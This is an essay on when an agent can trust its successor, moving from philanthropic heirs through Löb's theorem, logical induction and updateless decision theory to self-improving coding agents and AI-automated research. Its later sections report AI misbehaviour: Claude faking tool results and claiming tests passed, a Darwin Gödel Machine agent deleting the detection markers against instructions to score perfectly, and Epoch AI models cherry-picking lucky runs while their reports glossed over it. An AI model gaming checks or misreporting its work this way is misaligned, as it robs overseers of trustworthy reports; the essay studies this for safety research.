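Warren Buffett's daughter Susie has supported early education in the United States. His son Howard funds work on hunger and conflict abroad, recently in Ukraine, and his son Peter, with his wife Jennifer, has mostly tried to help women and girls. These causes cannot all be their father's first choice, yet he trusts all three children equally. He wrote in 2024 that they often disagree with him and with one another, but that their shared values do not waver. So he does not consider it a betrayal when an heir spends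 the money on something he would not have chosen.

A reasonable test is whether the founder would have accepted the change after learning what the heir has learned and hearing the heir's reasons. Jackson had always cared about what happened to enslaved people, so once slavery had ended, he would surely have wanted his trustees to give his money to former slaves rather than keep it.

The test is harder to apply when the heir's values have changed, not just the facts. Founders have usually changed some of their own values and are glad they did, so they can hardly object to every change in an heir's. They might accept a change that came from experience or a good argument, but not one that came from flattery, self-interest or a wish to fit in with colleagues. But the heir judges the old values by the new ones, and so sees all of these changes as improvements. The heir's approval is therefore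 very weak evidence that the founder would approve.

In 2015, Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, used Henry Ford II's resignation letter to defend the foundation's new focus on inequality. Ford had asked the trustees to strengthen and improve capitalism, and Walker argued that this meant dealing with its excesses and providing a stronger safety net. Conservatives had quoted the same letter for decades to argue that the foundation had betrayed its donors. Ford died in 1987, so he can't be asked which reading he intended. His grandson, Henry Ford III, joined the board in 2019, but the grandson's approval can't settle the matter either, because the family may have changed along with the foundation.

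Founders can avoid some of this uncertainty while they are alive. Buffett advises parents to show their grown children the will before signing it, and he has often adopted his own children's suggestions. Heirs who have argued with a founder know the reasons behind the instructions, which helps when the instructions no longer fit the circumstances. They also know how the founder responds to a good objection. Later successors will have to rely on the heirs' account of both.

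## Formal agents that trust their later selves without proof

Warren Buffett trusted his children because he had watched them give money away for 18 years, and he accepted some risk that they would disappoint him. A proof-based agent can't rely on a track record or act on a belief that is only probably true. Since 2013 a few researchers have looked for formal agents that can do both, mostly by replacing proofs with probabilities.

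### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem no longer holds when "the system proves $\varphi$" becomes "the agent gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least 90%". Stuart Armstrong worked this out in April 2013, and Demski and colleagues credit him with the observation.

A consistent system cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". But an agent can prove the version with probabilities, "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90%, then 0 = 1", if it knows that the probabilities it gives a statement and that statement's denial add up to 1. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that it gives this denial a probability close to 1 and therefore gives 0 = 1 less than 90%. The 90% sentence is then true because its first half is false, and the agent can prove it without proving that 0 = 1.

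Löb's own argument needs a system that can prove it has proved something. It fails for an agent that reasons with probabilities and may know them only approximately. If the agent gives $\varphi$ exactly 90%, it can be sure that it gives $\varphi$ at least 89.9%, or 89.99%, but not at least 90%. The argument needs the same threshold at two points, and this gap makes the two thresholds differ.

An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would run into paradox. An example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If the agent gives it 29%, the sentence is true. An agent that knew this would have to raise the probability to nearly 100%, which would make the sentence false. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed in 2013 that a consistent answer exists if the agent's self-knowledge is slightly imprecise. The agent gives the sentence almost exactly 30%,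 and is about 30% sure that the exact figure is very slightly below that.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced this result, Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle remained. Somebody still had to find a version that a computer could run, and then show step by step how a self-modifying agent would use it. Christiano, replying to the skeptics, also thought that using probabilities had weakened an impossibility result but had not produced a working agent.

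Armstrong's argument shows only that an agent can trust its own probabilities in this sense without contradicting itself. It gives the agent no reason to think that claims it later considers 90% likely will usually be true.

### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction, a theory of reasoning, provides such a reason, at least in the long run. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted to describe good reasoning about facts that follow from what the reasoner already knows, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about such facts. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

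In their theory, a slow program proves theorems one after another while the reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences, including ones the program has not reached yet, and revises them every day. These probabilities also serve as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the sentence a 50% probability must buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents.

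The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never go beyond some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, according to the definition in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory. ("Efficiently computable" means that the trader's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

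Suppose the reasoner always charges 20 cents for a share in "the $n$th digit of π is a 7". About one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that sells one share for each digit collects 20 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, so it is about $100 ahead after 1,000 digits, and its profit can keep growing forever. A logical inductor must therefore learn to charge about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. If there is, some other trader will use that method, and the inductor must learn it too.

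Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard. It simulates a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget. Every day it looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing, whether the sentences turn out true or false. A trader that has made money can place bigger bets, so it affects the prices more. This formalizes judging by track record, since methods of prediction gain influence by having been right.

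### Trusting tomorrow's prices

A logical inductor also learns to trust its own later beliefs. Let $E_n(X)$ be its estimate, on day $n$, of some quantity $X$ between 0 and 1. Let $f(n)$ be a later day, such as day $2n$, and let $w$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the prices on that later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$E_n(X \cdot w) \approx E_n\bigl(E_{f(n)}(X) \cdot w\bigr)$$

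where $\approx$ means that the difference shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows. Today's estimate of $X$ thus matches today's estimate of what the inductor will later think of $X$, and this remains true if we look only at cases picked out by the later prices.

Now let $X$ be 1 if the sentence $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false. Let $w$ be 1 when the later price of $\varphi$ is clearly above $p$ and 0 when it is below $p$, with a narrow ramp in between. Wherever $w$ is above 0, the later estimate of $X$ is above $p$, so

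$$E_n(X \cdot w) \gtrsim p \cdot E_n(w)$$

This is the self-trust theorem. Dividing by $E_n(w)$, when that isn't too small, gives roughly

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

If the inductor learned only that it would later give $\varphi$ more than 90%, it would now give $\varphi$ at least about 90%. This is the condition for total trust, with the inductor's later self in place of the expert. The first formula extends the condition from yes-or-no questions to quantities, which total trust also requires. The ramp allows for the same slight imprecision in self-knowledge that made Armstrong's escape possible.

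A trader could make money from an inductor that lacked this trust. Suppose the inductor keeps charging 60 cents for shares in sentences on condition that their later price will be above 80 cents. The trader buys these shares. If the later price is above 80 cents, the trader sells and makes more than 20 cents per share. Otherwise, it gets its money back. The trader can do this without knowing whether any of the sentences are true.

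Self-trust alone also proves little, because a reasoner that never changed its mind would have it too. The later prices deserve trust because other traders make money whenever the prices keep missing the truth. In the human cases, someone had to collect the track record and decide how much trust it justified, whereas here both follow from a single rule.

However, the rule holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so even the first trillion days of prices could be nonsense. Payor (2025), in the discussion of *Working through a small tiling result*, gives this as a reason why probabilities based on logical induction might still lack proper grounding. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to choose a successor on a particular day, since the theorem can't rule out that the prices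 are nonsense that day.

The theorem also covers only the inductor's trust in itself running the same algorithm with more time to compute, not trust in a successor with a different design. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and point out that it does not make decisions.

### From beliefs to choices

We can build a decision-making agent by having a logical inductor estimate what each action would lead to, then having the agent take the action with the best estimated outcome. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions every day, and its utility depends only on the sequence of choices. Under certain assumptions, it will eventually stop expecting to gain by handing its next $c$ decisions to some simple program, where $c$ is fixed.

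The proof begins with a single decision. The agent chooses whichever action it thinks is best, so it can't expect the program's choice to be better. With two decisions, tomorrow the agent will again judge its own choice to be at least as good as the program's, and the theorem about later estimates lets it adopt that judgment today. Repeating this step extends the proof to three decisions, then four, up to $c$.

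This result doesn't address most of what makes a successor hard to trust. The agent must be able to work out the program's choices in advance, so the proof fails if the program reacts to its surroundings or to the agent's own future prices. The result therefore gives the agent no way to judge a smarter program, whose choices it couldn't fully predict.

The agent also has trouble learning what a rewrite of its own code would do, because it learns from the results of its actions and gets no results from a rewrite it never makes. If it wrongly believes that a rewrite would be a disaster, it will avoid that rewrite and may never find out otherwise.

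The value of $c$ also cannot easily grow with time. The agent must assume that it would still judge well after any sequence of $c$ earlier choices, and there are $2^c$ such sequences. Ten choices give 1,024 sequences, and fifty give more than a million billion. Even in the long run, the agent may not have learned enough about all of them.

The difficulty is like that of a swimmer who wants to reach a distant island. She is sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but she isn't quite sure that she would keep going after each stroke. If the island keeps moving away, these doubts add up and she stays on the beach.

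### Leaving the later self alone

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choices instead of beliefs. A trustor trusts a trustee when it would not prefer to modify the trustee. The trustor does not have to think that the trustee is always right, only that none of the available changes would be an improvement. The definition also applies between people and AI systems. A person trusts an AI system if they have no reason to wish it were different, and an AI system trusts a person if it does not want to interfere when that person decides to shut it down.

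Agents of the usual kind can fail to trust themselves in this sense even when nothing is wrong with their goals or their competence. Imagine someone who can predict you perfectly and who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Someone who has already seen heads only loses money by paying, so an agent that thinks only about what can still happen will refuse. Before the toss, though, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

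$$\tfrac12 \times 100 - \tfrac12 \times 10 = 45$$

dollars on average, while being the sort that refuses is worth nothing. The earlier agent would therefore like to rewire its later self to pay.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation, so it pays the $10.

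In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, meaning a response to every situation it might meet. Demski and colleagues prove in their first theorem that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy in which it modifies itself. For every such policy, the agent could have chosen another that leads to exactly the same outward behavior without self-modification.

The proof requires a fair world, meaning one where results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. An agent that lost money for being written in C++, for example, would want to rewrite itself in another language.

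Demski and colleagues admit that the theorem is not very satisfying. An agent that has already chosen every response has no later decisions to trust, and a powerful agent could not plan for every situation in advance. They therefore turn to the original version of the theory, in which the agent chooses one response at a time and may be unsure what it will do in other situations.

### The red and green buttons

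An agent that chooses this way can undermine itself. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, then tell it that this is the second time and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having pressed, or going on to press, red the other time. Pressing red is then worth $5p$ dollars and pressing green $10(1-p)$, so red is better when

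$$5p > 10(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac23$$

| Chance that the other press is red | Value of red | Value of green | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $5.00 | Green |
| 60% | $3.00 | $4.00 | Green |
| 70% | $3.50 | $3.00 | Red |
| 90% | $4.50 | $1.00 | Red |

An agent that starts out 70% sure it will press red the other time will press red both times and get $5, which confirms its low expectation of itself. It would get $10 if it could press green now and rewire its later self to press green too, so it has good reason to modify itself.

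The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the one it would take. An agent stuck on red does not meet this condition, because pressing green twice is better overall but a single press of green looks worse. Given this assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.

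Demski and colleagues criticize their own result here too. The agent trusts itself because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because it has considered how it makes decisions.

### Faith in one's own best choice

Their third theorem does have the agent reason about how it decides. Let $V(a,b)$ be the agent's estimate of how things will go if it does $a$ now and its later self does $b$. Let $V(a)$ be its estimate if it does $a$ and leaves its later self alone. Finally, let $B$ stand for "whatever later action belongs to the best combined plan". The agent can understand this description without knowing which action it refers to. The argument then goes

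$$V(\text{rewire to do } b) \le \max_{a,b} V(a,b) \le \max_a V(a,B) = \max_a V(a)$$

The first step uses fairness. A robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will later do $b$ does no better than one that only pretends to do so but does $b$ anyway. The last step assumes that there are no traps like the red button and that the agent is certain its later self will follow the same decision rule. The agent doesn't need to know what that rule will choose, so this step is consistent with Vinge's principle.

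The middle step is an assumption that Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent must expect at least as much value when it assumes its later self will do whatever is best as when it assumes any particular later action it can name.

Suppose an agent thinks that turning left later would be worth 50 units and turning right 40. The theorem requires it to value letting its later self take whichever turn it calculates to be better at 50 or more. That seems natural, because the later self can always turn left. But an agent that suspects its later calculations will go wrong might value its later self's choice at only 45 units, and would then prefer to rewire itself to turn left. A founder who leaves her heirs detailed instructions because she expects their judgment to do worse than her rules is in the same position. The theorem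 excludes agents with this kind of doubt.

Demski and colleagues say much the same. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call the assumption almost a violation of Vinge's principle. A chess player who thinks for another minute expects to find a better move, but has only a rough idea of how much better it will be.

The theorem also allows only small modifications, each of which sets in advance the agent's response to a single future situation. Installing a successor would change every later response at once. Demski and colleagues hope to relax this limit but expect some of it to remain for agents that learn, since no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. The theorem assumes shared goals, because the later self has the same goals and starting beliefs as the earlier one.

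### Letting the agent make mistakes

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace faith with something an agent could learn. Suppose the agent may undervalue its later self's best choice by up to $\varepsilon$ units. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, to give the work its full title, shows that the error passes through the rest of the argument without growing:

$$V(\text{rewire to do } b) \le \max_a V(a) + \varepsilon$$

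The agent in the last example undervalued its later self by 5 units, so it could never expect to gain more than 5 units by rewiring itself. A suitable learning agent's average error falls to zero over time.

A falling average still permits disasters. If the agent makes a serious error on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it will make only seven in its first million days, and the average will keep falling towards zero, but the errors will never stop. A single error in choosing a successor could be disastrous. The work also needs either extra assumptions about how the agent's decisions affect one another or an agent that deliberately explores its options. Exploring does little harm in Go, but an agent can't safely try out a successor that might be catastrophic.

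Demski and colleagues face a different problem when they try to combine their theory with logical induction. An updateless agent acts on commitments it would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues want the agent to rely on its later, better beliefs whenever this does no harm.

They illustrate this with a new version of the coin game, in which the coin may be biased and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, and the agent now puts the chance of heads at $h$, it should pay only when $100(1-h) > 10h$, that is, when $h$ is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay. Demski and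 colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they do not yet know how to define an "observation" when the agent learns something by thinking.

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the idea that self-modification is a special kind of action that always works. Any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's later thinking. For example, a robot might damage its own processor in a fall. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that letting the separate decisions of one agent communicate could improve the earlier theorems. In the two-button case, this might help because the agent could leave itself a note reading "I pressed green". Its later self would then gain $10 by pressing green and nothing by pressing red. Demski describes the paper as an incremental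 improvement.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor went back to proofs. In his example, somebody offers a program chocolate and the chance to name a successor, which will get the same two offers. The designer wants every program in the line to accept the chocolate.

In an obvious design, a program accepts a successor only after proving that the successor and every later program in the line will take the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, such a program cannot accept a copy of itself.

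Payor changes the definition of "good". To count as good, a program $X$ must now take the chocolate and accept only successors that can be *proved* good under the same definition. With $\Box$ for "there is a proof that", the new condition is

$$\text{good}(X) \leftrightarrow X \text{ takes the chocolate} \,\wedge\, \forall Y\,\bigl(X \text{ accepts } Y \to \Box\,\text{good}(Y)\bigr)$$

We can write a program that accepts the chocolate and exactly those successors it can prove good. To show that this program is good, we have to show that every successor it accepts is provably good, which is true by design. The program can prove this too, so it accepts a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same.

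The program only has to establish that there will be a proof that its successor is good. It doesn't have to infer from this that the successor is good. We can make that inference from outside the program. If the proofs are sound, the first successor is good, so it takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors, and the same holds for each successor after it. The program still can't reason this way about itself, but Payor's weaker requirement makes it behave as if it trusted its successors.

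The definition refers to itself, and one reader worried that many different properties might fit it and that programs using different ones would not trust each other. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all these properties are provably equivalent.

Payor calls the method brittle and notes that another forum member had suggested it 13 years earlier. His program rejects some successors that seem safe. For instance, it rejects one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because the program can't derive a proof of goodness from a proof that one exists.

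The method also depends on the kind of goal. The chocolate goal requires every program in the line to do its own part. In the procrastination paradox, the goal is only that somebody presses a button at some point. The matching definition would count a program as good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. A program that always hands over to a copy of itself is then good if and only if it is provably good, and by Löb's theorem any sentence with that property is provable. The program is therefore provably good, even though neither it nor any of its copies ever presses the button.

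### Trusting a system to be always right

These results all weaken what the trustor has to believe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show what happens when the trustor believes a great deal. They consider AI systems that answer questions or reply "don't know", and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
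- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of tests or for any other reason.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can find a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Suppose a system $A$ judges whether computer programs always finish running. In the simplest case, where $A$ itself always finishes, we can write a program $G$ that takes any program $P$ and runs $A$ on it. If $A$ answers that $P$ always finishes, $G$ runs $P$ on $P$'s own code and then returns a different result. Otherwise, $G$ stops at once.

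If $A$ is accurate, $G$ always finishes, because it runs $P$ only when $P$ finishes. Anyone who trusts $A$ can therefore prove in a few lines that $G$ always finishes. But $A$ has to answer "don't know" to the same question. If it answered that $G$ always finishes, $G$ would run on its own code and have to return a result different from its own result, which is impossible.

Adding the right answer to $A$ doesn't help, because the improved system has a new troublesome program. Allowing probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always finish and whose stated probabilities are never off by more than 25 percentage points. For each such system, they construct a program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, but the system must reply "don't know" when asked about it.

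The people who trust $A$ can do better than $A$ on this question because they assume that $A$ is accurate, which $A$ can't safely assume about itself. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ has the same advantage over a successor that reasons in $T_6$. Another machine that assumed $A$ was accurate could produce the same proof, so the theorem doesn't show that human minds are special.

Panigrahy and Sharan stress that a system may still solve a vast number of useful problems, because their proof guarantees failure only on specially built ones. Their definition of trust is also much narrower than what a trustor usually needs. It requires the trustor to assume that the system is never wrong, which few patients assume about their doctors, and it leaves out the system's goals. A perfectly accurate adviser could still mislead by choosing which questions to answer. An agent could also endorse a successor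 that is sometimes wrong, or that can't solve a puzzle about its own code, if the agent expected to do worse by changing the successor or keeping control.

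## AI systems that help to build their successors

The agents in these theorems are hypothetical, but AI companies already use real AI systems to help build the next ones, without a proof that the next model will act well. METR, a research group that tests AI models, studied this at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It estimated that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR thought that AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the difference. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

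Computer scientists have designed programs that improve themselves with proofs, and others that improve themselves with tests.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, and the other, the proof searcher, goes through possible rewrites of the whole program and tries to prove that one of them would help. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, the rewards it can earn, and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The searcher continues until it proves that

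$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is})$$

where $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code as it is keeps searching, so the expected value of leaving the code alone includes the value of better rewrites that the machine might find later. A rewrite that raised the machine's earnings by 10% would not qualify if it blocked one that would raise them by 50% and that the machine would probably find tomorrow. Schmidhuber therefore describes any rewrite that passes the test as globally optimal, given the axioms and the original search method.

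Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every change that it cannot prove to be an improvement. Engineers constantly make improvements without such a proof, and often nobody could provide one. A programmer who gives an AI system a new tool for testing code usually expects it to help, but the tool may confuse the system, and no one can derive from axioms which will happen. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that the restriction should not worry us because people can't do much without a proof either. The Löbian obstacle also applies if the rewritten machine will go on acting on proofs from the same axioms.

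### A machine that runs tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with coding tests. They started with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rewriting) never changed. The agent could rewrite only the Python code around it, which determined what tools the model had and how it went about a task. They ran the system for 80 rounds, each of which went like this:

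1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and having many children already makes it less likely.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and if it does well enough it tries more tasks.

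An agent that scores worse than its parent can stay in the archive and have children of its own. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the system did worse, because one bad change made every later change harder.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. A human engineer might have made most of the improvements. For example, the first agent could only change a file by overwriting all of it, while later ones could replace a single passage. Later agents also tried a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt.

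Picking the best of many test scores exaggerates progress. Suppose that 80 agents are equally good and would each solve 40% of tasks in the long run. If each one tries 60 tasks, luck alone will probably give the best of them a score of about 55%. Something like this may have happened with Polyglot, where the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set. Most of the gain was real, though, because it survived changes of model and of test:

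| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

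When its record of a task grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. It might report that every test had passed when none had been run. Zhang and colleagues ran their system for another 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this.

To measure the problem, the researchers used special markers that an agent's code put in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text that Claude had written itself, the scoring program counted this as imitating a tool. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, after its ancestors had found better ways to detect and remove the false reports.

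Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

Anyone who relied on the scores would have picked this agent over the honest one. Zhang and colleagues had even hidden the scoring program from the agents, because agents that could see it defeated the measurement more often. The agent could have done this without intending to deceive them, because a system that tries many changes and favors high scores will favor any change that raises the score, including one that damages the measurement.

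The agent's changes take up only a few lines of code, so a person who reads them can see what went wrong. That will get harder if successors make long changes that people cannot follow.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at coding will also be better at improving its own code. Later in 2025, a team at KAUST, a Saudi Arabian university, found that this assumption often fails. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the team observed that an agent's own score poorly predicts how valuable its descendants will be.

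The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, a biology term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose every agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its three children solve 20 each, while agent B solves 24 and its three children solve 33 each. A's own score is higher, 50% to 40%. But A's clade has solved 90 of 240 tasks, or 38%, and B's has solved 123, or 51%, so B looks like the better parent. The system also allows for luck. For each clade, it draws a success rate at random from those that fit the results so far, then favors the clade with the highest draw, so clades with few results still get a chance.

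Programmers can produce dozens of descendants of an AI system in a few weeks and test them all, whereas a founder cannot run her heirs' lives several times to see how well they choose later trustees.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the KAUST team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could do everything a Gödel machine does. This makes the connection between the two designs exact. But the true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system can only estimate it from those it has already tested. The estimate uses only test scores, so a family of agents that had all inherited the missing markers would look excellent.

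In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turned test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite that procedure too, because an agent that gets better at a task such as writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Their agents gave themselves a lasting memory and began to track their own performance. Methods of improvement that agents had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then helped them learn to grade mathematics. The researchers say they have not yet shown that improvement speeds itself up, and they kept the tests fixed throughout.

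Most of this work relies on fixed tests, which is a weakness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, points out that these systems generally assume a test will remain valid as the agents improve. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators along with its agents, and checks the evaluators against existing grades and accept-or-reject decisions. This should help when a test has become too easy, but it still depends on someone having judged similar work correctly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions another recent system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes cheating harder but may not prevent it, since the agent that deleted the markers had never seen the scoring program either.

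### When a failed test costs too much

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that statistical testing does not suit changes that could fail catastrophically. The Darwin Gödel Machine may look like a counterexample, since it changed itself many times without proofs and got much better.

Zhang and colleagues designed their system so that a bad change would waste some computing but do no other harm. Each agent ran in a sealed-off environment with a strict time limit. If a child agent could no longer edit code, the system discarded it and went back to the archive, which no child could damage. The agents also could not alter the language model or the rules for choosing parents.

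Yudkowsky was concerned with changes that leave no archived version to go back to. If a successor would do something disastrous once it had enough power, the only direct test is to give it that power. Developers can test it in a simulation instead, but then they have to assume that it would behave the same way in the real situation. The success of the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't support that assumption, though it shows how much a system can gain from trial and error while people can still undo its mistakes.

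### Proofs that a program can check

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed, and it states that

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2, -4, -6, \dots, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

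where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of the complex number $s$. The proof was 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the day after its release.

They could do this because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. This takes no insight, so the kernel can check a proof it could never have found.

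A reader therefore doesn't need to know whether Claude is honest or good at mathematics. The reader has to trust the kernel, which other people can test with their own checkers, and has to check that the final statement and its definitions express the Riemann hypothesis. The final statement is about as long as the formula above, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it. Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because the proof is finished and the checker can go through all of it.

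A proof of this kind that a successor will act well would be very useful, but the statement to be proved is hard to write down. For example, nobody can define "approve" or "carefully" precisely enough for a checker to verify the statement "in every situation, the successor will choose an action that its builder would approve of after thinking it over carefully". A careless definition would be worse than none, since a valid proof of the wrong statement could persuade people to trust a dangerous successor.

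Even with a perfect definition, the proof would depend on axioms about the world. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from an axiom about how people behave, but it cannot check whether the axiom is true. A successor built like today's models would also be a neural network with an enormous number of learned parameters, and nobody knows how to derive from them what it would do in every situation it might face. If it reasoned well, much of its later behavior would depend on arguments it had not thought of yet, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

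A developer can still ask a successor for checkable proofs of separate pieces of its work. These proofs would make the successor useful for mathematics and some kinds of software, but they would not show whether the developer should let it act unchecked.

### What developers rely on now

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses the closely related question of when AI could safely take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He distinguishes evaluating the work an AI produces from evaluating the process that produced it. A computer-checked proof is the extreme case of the first, because how the proof was produced doesn't matter at all.

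How well people can judge research by inspecting it depends on the kind of research. Research that aims to raise an agreed number, such as a test score, is the easiest to judge. In ordinary experimental science, people can repeat an experiment or look for flaws in it. Conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument about a future agent's motives is sound, is the hardest to judge, and experts may disagree about it for decades. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental side of alignment research first and using the results to make AI systems more trustworthy for the conceptual side. He treats AI systems that deliberately do bad work as a separate danger, and worries that developers will not have, or will not take, enough time to do any of this properly.

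Even work that aims to improve a score on an agreed measure needs careful review. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a good, recently published method that neither model had seen.

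Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After allowing for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which can make a useless method look good, just as picking the best of 80 equal agents can. Their reasoning records show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also made old ideas seem new.

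Owen and Bye leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. Either way, a person must check all the work, which takes away much of the benefit of delegating it. The reviewers had a published method to compare with and could see the models' reasoning. They would have neither advantage with a successor that worked on a problem no human had solved and did not write its reasoning down.

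In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A related article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that most tests of research ability cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Good scores on those tests are weak evidence that a model can judge which results matter.

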